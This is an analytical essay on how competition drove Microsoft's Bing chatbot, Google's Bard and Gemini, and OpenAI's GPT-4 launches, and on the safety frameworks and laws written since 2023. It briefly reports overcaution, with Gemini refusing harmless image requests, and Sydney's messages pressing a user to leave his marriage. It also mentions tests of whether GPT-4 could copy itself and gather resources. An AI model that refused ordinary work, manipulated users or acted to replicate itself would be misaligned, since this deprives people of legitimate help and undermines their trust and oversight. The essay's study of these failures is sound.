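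To test on a larger scale, Microsoft's experts wrote templates for conversations that might lead to harmful replies. A second chatbot played the user and followed the templates. GPT-4 then labelled each conversation as harmful or not, using guidelines that Microsoft had refined until the labels mostly agreed with those of human reviewers. This let the team measure the effect of a new safeguard across many conversations each time it changed the product.

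That was much more than OpenAI is known to have done in the two weeks before ChatGPT. But the templates, like a red team, covered only problems that someone had thought of. Microsoft listed hate speech, violence, self-harm and inaccurate information among the dangers it had considered. Chatbot messages meant to break up a user's marriage do not fit any of those categories well. Microsoft also wrote that it learned about the drift in long sessions "during the preview period", so its earlier tests had either kept conversations short or failed to catch the problem.

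The testing was therefore too narrow, though neither brief nor careless. Several reports suggest that people who wanted more of it had little power to delay the launch. The fullest is a New York Times investigation from April 2023, reprinted in Communications Today as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. In spring 2022, ethicists and other employees warned in writing that a chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken people's critical thinking. Some also thought it was particularly risky to put a chatbot in a search engine, because the chatbot sometimes got facts wrong. Five current and former employees said that Microsoft did not consistently enforce its rules for responsible AI. Ethics specialists on the project reportedly could not find out what data OpenAI had used to train the model.

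During the same period, Microsoft was shrinking Ethics and Society, its central ethics team, which advised product groups on how to apply the company's principles. In October 2022 Microsoft moved most of the team's members elsewhere, and the few who remained joined daily meetings with the Bing team. Late that year John Montgomery, an AI executive, told workers that Satya Nadella and Scott were applying "very, very high" pressure to get the newest models to customers quickly. The quotation in *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* (Meyer, 2023) comes from Platformer, a technology newsletter that had heard a recording. Microsoft laid off the rest of the team in March 2023, after its members had documented further worries about the new Bing, including that users might become dependent on it or mistake it for a person.

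Microsoft disputed the conclusion people drew from this. Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, said that experts from across the company had worked on Bing, that key people had access to the training data and that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics. A spokesperson told Meyer that Microsoft had spent six years putting more ethics staff on its product teams. This may well be better, since an ethicist who works on a product every day knows it better than a visiting adviser, but that ethicist also reports to managers who want to ship the product.

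The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of rushing an unreleased version of GPT-4 into Bing, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. OpenAI had its own chatbot to promote and might have welcomed a slower competitor, but its warning proved accurate.

Microsoft executives defended the preview by saying that only public use could have revealed these faults. "You can't build the perfect product in a lab," Yusuf Mehdi, the vice president for consumer marketing, told the news site Axios that February. Scott told Roose that their conversation had revealed things that would be "impossible to discover in the lab". NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes Mehdi in arguing against this way of testing.

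Gupta, a member of the public, found something that professional testers had apparently missed, which supports part of this defence. But her complaint also weakens the case for the February preview, because Microsoft had already tested a version of Sydney on people. If someone had followed up the Indian complaints, the company could have launched with the five-turn limit instead of adding it ten days later, after the bad publicity had begun. Semafor also criticised Microsoft for not initially disclosing that it had tested the chatbot in India.

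### The Deployment Safety Board and the trial in India

Microsoft and OpenAI jointly reviewed new models through the Deployment Safety Board, which was separate from OpenAI's board of directors. According to Microsoft, the two companies had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review, either before a model's first release or before its use in another product. Their teams would give the joint board a written record of the risks they had found, how they had measured them and what they had done about them. Microsoft would then run its own safety review of the finished product.

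Formally, this gave OpenAI a say in how Microsoft used its models. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, alleged that Microsoft had ignored the arrangement. The New York Times published his account, and the NZ Herald also carried it. He said some OpenAI employees believed a version of Bing tested in India in 2022 contained GPT-4, which had not yet been released. He had heard that Microsoft did not get the joint board's approval for the test. He also said the board learned of the test from reports of Bing's strange behaviour and did nothing to stop the wider launch.

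Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, replied that the Indian tests had used neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the Indian testing was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint and that Microsoft denied it. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* notes that Microsoft later reversed its position and confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India.

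The New Yorker returned to the subject in April 2026. According to Madhyamam Online's summary, its reporters found that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance. As Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, left a meeting, an employee asked her whether she knew about "the breach" in India, according to a passage the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Sam Altman had not mentioned it during many hours of briefings. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine that the matter was "kind of completely ignored". The quoted passage calls the model an early version of ChatGPT, while the other accounts call it GPT-4.

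| Claim about the Indian trial | Who made it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bing used GPT-4 in India in 2022 | Kokotajlo and The New Yorker | Strong, because Microsoft confirmed it after denying it |
| The joint safety board had not approved the test | Kokotajlo, from colleagues, and The New Yorker | Fairly strong |
| OpenAI had advised against it | The New Yorker | Moderate, resting on one investigation |
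| The joint board knew of the strange replies and let the wider launch proceed | Kokotajlo, from colleagues | Weak, because it is second-hand |
| Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors | The New Yorker | Fairly strong, and similar to what two directors said about ChatGPT |
| Gupta's complaint was about GPT-4 | An inference from the dates | Weak, because Microsoft says Sydney ran on earlier models |

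If GPT-4 produced the replies Gupta posted, Microsoft had a direct warning about the model it was going to launch. If an older model produced them, the warning was less specific, and some of the trouble may have come from the instructions and character Microsoft gave Sydney, whichever model it ran on.

Microsoft may not have been the only partner willing to go around a safety review. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in 2026 that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Murati did not believe Altman had been telling the truth. Her testimony concerns a separate episode, but both accounts describe the same basic weakness in safety boards, which can review only the models that someone brings to them.

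### Why Microsoft took the risk

Search advertising brought in a small part of Microsoft's revenue, so the hypothesis predicts that the company would accept more risk with Bing than with its main products. The best evidence comes from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for Word, Excel and Outlook that also used OpenAI's models. When Microsoft announced it in March 2023, only 20 customers were testing it, and large businesses could not buy it freely until November. The same managers, under the same pressure for speed, had opened Bing's chatbot to people around the world through a waiting list. Comparing two Microsoft products avoids many of the differences that would affect a comparison between Microsoft and Google.

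Bing and the Office assistant differed in more than exposure. The Office assistant could read a company's emails and documents, so a fault might leak confidential information, a more serious failure than an insulting reply. Business customers also usually expect a long trial before they buy. Microsoft would have had reasons to release the assistant slowly even if it had earned no more than Bing.

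Low exposure also explains only why a failure seemed tolerable, not why Microsoft hurried. By summer 2022, months before ChatGPT's success, Nadella had decided that the technology was ready and was urging every product team to adopt it. Fear of ChatGPT as a rival therefore can't have started the push, though Bloomberg reports that ChatGPT's popularity strengthened the case for a wider test. Microsoft expected to win customers from Google, and some of its executives believed that the first company to launch would keep its lead. One of them, Sam Schillace, wrote in a March 2023 email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry about things Microsoft could fix later. He wrote this after the Bing launch, so it is better evidence of the mood at the company than of its reason for launching. In the decision rule, the hopes of winning customers and keeping a lead raise *G*, what the company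 expects to gain.

A simpler possibility is that Microsoft did not know how risky the release was. The hypothesis is about a company that sees a danger and accepts it, whereas Parakhin appears not to have seen this one. Limited exposure might still partly explain why, since a company with less to lose has less reason to look for complaints. But Microsoft spent months testing the chatbot, which is hard to reconcile with indifference, and it seems to have looked for problems in the wrong places.

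Microsoft's reactions to its two failures also suggest that *G* mattered. Neither Tay nor Bing threatened much of its core business, yet Microsoft withdrew Tay permanently and kept Bing running with a temporary limit on conversations. It did so partly for practical reasons. Tay posted hateful messages publicly on Twitter, and its way of learning from users would have been hard to make safe, while the limit fixed most of Bing's problems in a day. But Tay was also an experiment that wasn't part of any business, and Nadella was counting on Bing to take customers from Google.

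## Why Google released Bard after holding back

Google kept its chatbots from the public for nearly three years, then released Bard less than four months after ChatGPT appeared. Its owner, its business and many of its worries about chatbots stayed the same throughout those months, so its change of mind tests the hypothesis without the complications of comparing two companies.

### The "code red"

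Sundar Pichai took nine days to change Google's plans and wanted a set of AI products ready immediately, according to The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023). Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, had to win over the Advanced Technology Review Council, a normally cautious group of executives who discussed the safety of Google's products. On a Friday afternoon in December 2022, Walker told four employees that the agenda for the council's next meeting had changed, and they spent the next few days making new slides.

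Jen Gennai, who ran Google's Responsible Innovation group, attended the meeting and described it to her staff in a recording that the Times reviewed. According to the Communications Today reprint, she recalled that Walker told the executives, "This is the company priority," asked for their concerns and added, "Let's get in line." He told them to fast-track AI projects, though some executives said they would still maintain safety standards.

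That December, Grant and Metz reported in the Times that management had called the emergency a "code red" and that Google had reassigned people from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to work on new AI products. One executive described the effort as make or break for the company. Pichai invited Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, to review its AI strategy, although they had spent little time at the company since 2019.

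The alarm came months before Bard's release and concerned search in particular, so it is unusually good evidence that Google's managers thought waiting had become more harmful to the company.

In January 2023, Timnit Gebru, whom Google had forced out as co-leader of its Ethical AI team in 2020, made nearly the same argument as the hypothesis. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT*, she said Google had been slow because it lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation. Now, she said, its leaders might see "a threat to their core business, so maybe they should take a risk". Gebru was a critic with a grievance against Google, but she said this two months before it opened Bard to the public.

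### A faster review, and a stricter standard for search

A slide presentation from the same period described how Google would speed up. Under the "Green Lane" initiative, employees who checked that technology was fair and ethical would have to approve AI products faster. Google would also find ways for development teams to review their own work and would "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to take, according to the Times article that Khaleej Times republished. Sam Altman replied on Twitter that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase". He said OpenAI would accept less risk as its models became more powerful, though it had just launched ChatGPT after about two weeks of preparation.

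Google planned to accept more risk in some products than in others. For a demonstration of search with chatbot features, its priorities were accurate facts, safety and removing misinformation. For other products, it set a lower bar and would try to reduce such problems rather than prevent them. This is good evidence that exposure matters, since Google faced the same competitive threat across these products but was strictest about the one closest to its main source of profit. But people also rely on search for facts, so a company that cared only about its users might have set the same priorities.

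The presentation gives no sign that Google sped up because its safeguards had improved. In an analysis Google compiled, its tools for identifying hateful, toxic, sexual and violent content did worse than OpenAI's, according to OpenAI's self-reported figures.

Gennai discussed lower standards with her group in December. According to Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation, Google scored products in several categories to decide whether they were ready for release. Child safety still required a score of 100 per cent, but Gennai suggested that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for fairness, Google's term for reducing bias.

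The reviewers may never have had much power. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of most products were almost entirely voluntary, and Gebru said that people who warned of harm had never had real influence. If they were right, executives were mainly responsible for keeping LaMDA, Google's earlier chatbot, from the public. The code red then changed the executives' minds, which led to the faster review.

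### The advertisement and the $100 billion fall

Pichai (2023) announced Bard on 6 February 2023 in *An important next step on our AI journey*. Bard used a smaller version of LaMDA that needed much less computing power, so Google could offer it to more people. Google planned to give it to outside "trusted testers" first and to the public within weeks. Pichai suggested using Bard to explain discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope to a nine-year-old.

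Google's advertisement showed Bard answering a question about the James Webb Space Telescope's discoveries. The answer included the false claim that Webb had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. The European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope had done so in 2004. NASA had announced the previous September that Webb had taken its first direct image of such a planet, so Bard may have confused Webb's first image with the first ever taken.

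Reuters pointed out the mistake on 8 February, just before Google presented its AI plans at a live-streamed event. Coulter and Bensinger report in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad* that Alphabet's shares fell as much as 9 per cent that day and the company lost about $100 billion in market value.

Bard's wrong answer about a telescope may not account for all of the $100 billion fall in Alphabet's market value, though people often blame it for the whole loss. The fall was larger than Alphabet's entire operating profit for 2022, which is a lot for one factual error, and investors had other news to react to. Google's presentation did not explain how or when Bard would become part of search. Microsoft had launched its new Bing the day before, and its shares rose by about 3 per cent as Alphabet's fell. Because the error, the disappointing presentation and the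 competitor's launch came within about a day of each other, even an event study could not separate their effects.

Any investors who sold because of the error might have feared that false answers would damage trust in Google, which is the risk in the hypothesis. Or they might have taken the error as a sign that Google was behind Microsoft and rushing to catch up. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, favoured this second explanation. A loss of trust would be a reason for Google to slow down, but being behind Microsoft could be a reason to hurry even more. So the fall in the share price is poor evidence of how much a chatbot's mistakes harm a search company.

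A Google spokesperson said the error showed the importance of rigorous testing, which the company was starting that week with its trusted testers. Google had therefore advertised Bard's answers before that outside testing began.

### What employees found, and the March review

Google's employees tested Bard before the public did. One called it "a pathological liar". Another reported that its suggestions for landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and a third said its scuba-diving advice would probably cause serious injury or death. In February an employee called Bard "worse than useless" in a message and asked the company not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts wrong.

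These complaints show that people inside Google knew about serious faults. How common the faults were is unclear, because employees shared answers that alarmed them rather than a random sample. Insurance Journal reports that some other employees thought Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

In March two reviewers on Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation that recommended blocking the launch. They thought Bard was not ready, even with its safeguards. According to two people familiar with the process, Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks.

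Gennai gave a different account. She told the Times that reviewers were not supposed to say whether Google should go ahead, because Bard was an experiment. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and "actually added more risks and harms that needed consideration". In a statement to Bloomberg, she said that the decision was not hers alone and that she had passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with more training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

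| Question | The people familiar with the review | Gennai |
|---|---|---|
| What happened to the recommendation? | She removed it | Reviewers were not supposed to make one |
| What happened to the list of risks? | She made them look less severe | She corrected mistakes and added risks |
| Who decided to launch? | She overruled her team | A group of senior leaders |

Both accounts of the list of risks could be partly true, since a longer list can still describe each risk more mildly. Comparing the two versions of the document would settle much of the disagreement, but Google does not appear to have published either. In the two published statements, Gennai did not deny removing the recommendation.

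Employees said Google's leaders hoped that calling Bard an experiment would make the public more forgiving. By her account, the label also meant that the reviewers could describe the dangers but not recommend against the launch. Senior leaders may therefore have known every risk on the list without knowing that the reviewers thought Google should wait.

### The precautions Google kept

Google opened Bard on 21 March 2023 to people in the United States and Britain who signed up. *Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023) explained that Google had limited the number of exchanges in a conversation, partly to keep Bard on topic. Microsoft had limited Bing's conversations for similar reasons a month earlier. A pop-up message warned that Bard was an experiment and would not always be right. Bard also often offered several drafts of an answer, which made it harder to mistake any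 one for the definitive reply.

Hsiao and Collins included one of Bard's mistakes in their announcement. Bard had given the wrong scientific name for the ZZ plant when asked for easy indoor plants. Including the mistake was a sensible way to lower expectations after the telescope advertisement.

Google's most distinctive precaution was to keep Bard separate from search. Bard had its own website, with a "Google it" button that opened the search engine in a new tab so users could check an answer. At a staff meeting on 2 March, Jack Krawczyk, Bard's product lead, had insisted that "Bard is not search" and described it as a creative companion. But he admitted that Google could not stop people from using it like search (Mollman, 2023, *Google's head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees*). The separation was also incomplete because Bard's web address contained Google's name.

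These limits fit the hypothesis fairly well. ChatGPT gave Google a reason to launch Bard, but Google still had a search business to protect, so it kept Bard somewhat separate from search. Fortune (2023) gave the same explanation at the time, noting that a backlash could hurt Google's advertising business. The limits did not last long, and in May Google dropped the waiting list and opened Bard to more than 180 countries and territories.

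### What else ChatGPT changed

ChatGPT threatened Google's search business, but Google also learned from it. Nick Fox, a Google executive who helped create its search engine, said in 2026 that he had been surprised by how slow and inaccurate ChatGPT was, and that people embraced it anyway. If Google had underestimated the demand for an unreliable chatbot, it would have had a reason to release Bard even without a threat to search. People had also grown used to chatbots making mistakes, so Bard might damage Google's reputation less than LaMDA would have a year earlier.

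Fox still thought Google had been right not to release its products sooner. Smith (2026), in *Google's Nick Fox on remaking its search engine*, took him to mean that Google's brand required a competitor to go first. This view is plausible, though convenient for a Google executive speaking to advertisers. The hypothesis doesn't account for it. A rival's launch can make a release safer for the company that follows, as well as giving that company more to lose by waiting.

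Google's rush to release Bard looks much more like fear of losing business than a response to learning that people liked chatbots. If Google had only learned about that demand, it could have let its reviewers finish and considered their advice. Instead, it reassigned staff, brought back its founders and told its executives to comply. Both the new information and the fear probably mattered, and we can't fully separate their effects by looking at decisions made after ChatGPT's launch.

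Pressure from regulators is a weaker explanation for the change. Google's presentation listed antitrust among the main risks of the new technology, alongside copyright and privacy, and Walker was responsible for defending the company in a major antitrust case. That pressure may have contributed to Google's earlier caution, but it was still there when Google sped up.

The Justice Department's case that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly came to trial in September 2023. According to *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance* (Alba and Nylen, 2023), the two sides agreed in court the next month that Google had hidden its lead in AI for years, but disagreed about why. A company with little competition has less reason to risk an unreliable new product, so the delay also fits the government's case.

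### Gemini's images of people

Google renamed Bard to Gemini in February 2024 and added a feature for making pictures, including of people. The pictures caused a scandal within three weeks. When users asked for Nazi-era German soldiers, Gemini produced a racially diverse group, and it added non-white people to pictures of America's Founding Fathers, according to MobileSyrup (2024). Users also complained that it refused to make pictures of white people. Google paused the generation of all images of people on 22 February, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

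The next day, Raghavan (2024) apologised in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* for pictures that were inaccurate or even offensive. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* quotes him calling the results "embarrassing and wrong".

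Much of this failure came from a precaution against stereotypes, which image generators often reproduce from their training data. Google had particular reason to worry about race because in 2015 its Photos service had labelled pictures of a Black software developer and his friend as "gorillas". A tester who asked Gemini for a picture of a nurse would have seen the tuning work as planned, and would have found the fault only by asking for a group whose members really had looked alike.

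Prabhakar Raghavan also ran search and advertising, which bring in most of Google's money, as Gizmodo (2024) noted. In his apology, he warned that Gemini would make mistakes and recommended Google Search for reliable information on current events and other sensitive subjects. He was still trying to separate search from the chatbot's failures, a year after Krawczyk had told employees that the two were different products. Google did not start letting Gemini generate images of people again until late August, beginning with paying customers.

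### AI Overviews

Google could not draw that distinction three months later, because the mistakes appeared in search itself. On 14 May 2024 it began showing AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model, above the ordinary results in the United States. Volunteers had been testing an earlier version since May 2023. Within days of the launch, users were sharing an answer that suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off, and another that recommended eating at least one small rock a day. The glue suggestion came from an old joke on Reddit, and the rock suggestion came from the satirical newspaper The Onion.

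These errors had a different cause from many of LaMDA's. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, explained in *AI Overviews: About last week* (2024) that the system summarised pages found through search. It could therefore repeat a joke from a real page as fact. Hardly anyone had seriously asked how many rocks to eat, so there were few sensible pages to find. Giving a model sources, as the LaMDA team had done, helps only if the sources are good and the model interprets them correctly.

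Reid said some of the most widely shared screenshots were fake. Google made more than a dozen changes, including limits on satire and on advice from users' posts. She also reported that AI Overviews had breached Google's content policies on fewer than one in seven million of the unique queries where they appeared. That figure covers harmful or obscene material, so it does not measure how often the summaries were wrong.

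| Product | Connection to search | Months after ChatGPT's launch | Google's response to the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | Separate website with a link to search | Under 4 | Went ahead with a limited release |
| Gemini's images of people | Part of the separate chatbot | About 14 | Paused them for six months |
| AI Overviews | Above ordinary search results | About 17 | Kept them, with more limits |

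Google waited much longer to show AI answers to all its search users than to release a separate chatbot. The hypothesis predicts this delay, but cost could also explain it, because running a language model for a large share of all searches became less expensive during those months.

Google's responses to the two failures of 2024 fit less well. It withdrew Gemini's pictures of people, which were further from its core business, and kept AI Overviews, which were central to it. The reasons were partly practical. Google could turn off the pictures without losing the rest of Gemini, and it could block AI Overviews for particular kinds of search. Withdrawing the overviews altogether would also have left search without Google's main answer to ChatGPT. By October Google was extending them to more than 100 countries.

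The damage to Google's core business was too small to see in the accounts. Alphabet's revenue from search and related advertising rose from about $175 billion in 2023 to $198 billion in 2024. It might have risen further without the jokes about glue, and a more harmful mistake could have cost much more. Google's executives had feared for years that a chatbot's false answers would damage trust in search, but most people kept searching after false answers appeared at the top of the results page.

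## The release rules written since 2023

OpenAI published almost nothing about its tests of ChatGPT, but it handled its next model, GPT-4, much more carefully. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it under its own name on 14 March 2023. In between, its staff and more than 50 outside experts looked for faults, and on launch day OpenAI published a long system card about what they found. Governments have since turned parts of this routine into voluntary promises and then into laws.

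### How OpenAI tested GPT-4

The experts worked in fields such as cybersecurity, chemistry and international security. One connected GPT-4 to chemical search tools, then had it propose variations on a known leukaemia drug and look for a supplier. This was to show that someone might do the same with a dangerous compound. OpenAI used the experts' findings to train the model further. In OpenAI's own tests, the launch version responded to requests for forbidden material 82 per cent less often than GPT-3.5.

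The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to other computers and acquire resources without human help, and concluded that the versions it tried were ineffective at this. But those versions were somewhat weaker than the one OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts, and OpenAI did not let the center fine-tune the model for the task. OpenAI disclosed both limits in the system card.

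None of these testers could decide whether OpenAI should launch, and OpenAI noted in the card that taking part did not mean endorsing its plans. OpenAI also asked expert forecasters how the launch might speed up competition between labs. They predicted that waiting another six months and publicising the model more quietly would slow that competition. OpenAI reported this in the card and launched without the extra six months. Like the red team, the forecasters had no power over the decision. They had considered only the effect on competition, so their prediction doesn't prove that the launch was a mistake.

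The card also came late, after Microsoft had put GPT-4 into Bing. Even a card published on launch day lets the public judge a release only after the developer has decided on it, and several of the later laws set launch day as the deadline.

### Promises made to governments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the Biden administration that before releasing any model more powerful than the best then available, they would test it themselves and have outsiders test it. They also promised to publish reports on new models' abilities, limits and safety tests. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Adobe, made similar promises in September. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* pointed out that they faced no punishment for breaking their promises.

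American consumer law forbids deceptive claims, so a regulator might still act against a company that broke a public promise. The regulator would have to show that the promise was specific enough to break, which would be hard here because "external testing" could mean anything from an afternoon's work by two experts to six months of work by 50.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. They also promised to publish their plans by the next summit, in February 2025. On paper this was a much stronger commitment than earlier ones, because it covered training as well as release. But each company chose its own thresholds, and no outside body was responsible for checking them. Some companies later fell short of their promises.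 Google, for example, published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro late.

### From a test to a launch decision

The plans that companies promised in Seoul are called frontier safety frameworks. Each is a written policy in which a developer sets out the safeguards it must have before further training or releasing a model with certain dangerous capabilities. Anthropic published the first, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year.

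Anthropic's launch of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 illustrates how a framework works. In one test of whether the model could help people plan a biological attack, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring biological weapons. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, while those who also had Opus 4, without its usual safeguards, scored 63 per cent. The margin of error was 13 percentage points either way for each group, so the trial measured the size of the improvement only roughly.

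Anthropic then compared its test results with a threshold in its policy. A model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it. Anthropic was not sure that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it could not rule that out as it had for earlier models.

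The policy tied this threshold to a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3. Some protected the model's weights from theft, for example by limiting how fast data could leave Anthropic's servers. Others were meant to stop users from getting help with weapons. These included classifiers, separate programs that monitor conversations and block dangerous answers. Anthropic applied the safeguards to Opus 4 as a precaution and released it on 22 May. It judged that Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model launched the same day, did not need them.

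The policy left the decision to Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, another executive. Eight days before the launch, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that the company no longer had to protect the weights against some sophisticated insiders. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* describes the general weakness of letting companies classify their own models, which is quick but involves no independent verification. Still, Anthropic accepted extra cost and delay because of a danger it had not proved, which is some evidence that the framework affected what it did.

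### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic also said in its original policy that if the safeguards were not ready, it would pause training of more powerful models until it could meet its own safety requirements. This was the most demanding part of the policy and the one that most clearly distinguished Anthropic from its competitors.

Anthropic removed the promise in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer commit to pausing if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company would publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models. It also separated the steps it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take.

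Anthropic's main reason for the change was competition. In the new policy, it argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not help anyone if competitors were "blazing ahead". The company also thought it could not meet some of the old policy's future requirements by itself, such as protecting model weights from the most capable governments, which would probably take help from a government.

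Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, told TIME that the change was further evidence that society was unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI. He worried that without fixed thresholds, the danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Making a pause depend on a lead is also a problem, because a company in a close race can nearly always say that it isn't far enough ahead, and that is when it is most tempted to cut corners. In the decision rule's terms, Anthropic is now released from its promise when *W* is larger.

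The old promise was weaker than it sounded, though, because a footnote in the 2024 version already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the risk publicly and press the American government to regulate. The 2026 change turned this narrow exception for competition into a general one. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 also allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

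Anthropic's argument is reasonable if its pause would not affect anyone else. But part of the point of a public promise was to influence rivals and governments by showing them that a leading lab would accept a limit. We can't tell how well that would have worked, because Anthropic withdrew the promise without ever publicly invoking it to stop training a model.

### Government testing before release

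Governments can test models themselves if companies let them. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the American government's AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. Britain's institute made similar arrangements, and the two institutes tested models together that autumn. They could report faults and suggest improvements, but the agreements did not let them block a release.

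President Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 that extended this kind of access. The order asked for a month of access to advanced models before their release, compared with 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). A consultant quoted by PPC Land (2026) said that Trump had delayed signing the stricter draft after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the final order.

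*The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) describes a scheme in which companies may submit a model up to 30 days before release. The White House discussed the details with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in August. The threshold for which models are advanced enough for the scheme is classified, so outsiders can't check whether a company failed to submit a model that met it. The scheme is separate from the limits the government placed on particular models that year.

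### The White House accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, particularly for dangers involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and to ensure that the models did not break into other systems.

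An internal team at each company and an outside auditor or evaluator are both to check that these controls work and report to an independent committee of the company's board. This addresses a weakness in GPT-4's testing, because people who find a problem could tell someone who does not run the product. It might also have helped OpenAI's directors, who say they learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

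But the accord does not specify when a company must delay a launch. In the text quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the companies promise to fix any problems they find, but do not say whether they must do so before release. They do not promise to publish the audits either. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common auditor or testing method. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding, which means no court can enforce it.

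### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act is the strongest of these rules on paper. Since August 2025 it has applied to any company that puts a new general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever the company is based. The company must document the model, publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy.

Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", those whose harms could spread widely through society. Gipiškis and colleagues explain that the Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, but a model trained with fewer can also qualify because of its capabilities. The developer must test such a model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce any risks the tests reveal. It must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

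The Act is vague about how to do this, so independent experts drew up a Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. A company that signs the Code's safety chapter agrees to set its own risk thresholds in a written framework. By the time it puts a covered model on the market, it must also send the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable. In most cases it must also bring in independent evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

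The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A recall would have little effect on weights that people have already downloaded.

### California, New York and Illinois

With SB 53, California became the first American state to pass a safety law aimed at the most powerful models, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes in *California's SB 53*. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as much narrower and "very light-touch", with transparency as its main method.

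The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", who train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They must publish a report on the intended uses and restrictions of each new or substantially changed model by the time it launches. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Their launch reports must summarise their tests for catastrophic risk and how far outsiders took part in them.

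The law does not set a test that a model must pass. A large developer can face a fine for breaking its own framework, which gives frameworks legal force they lacked in Seoul. But the developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It also has an incentive to keep the framework vague, because vague commitments are harder to break.

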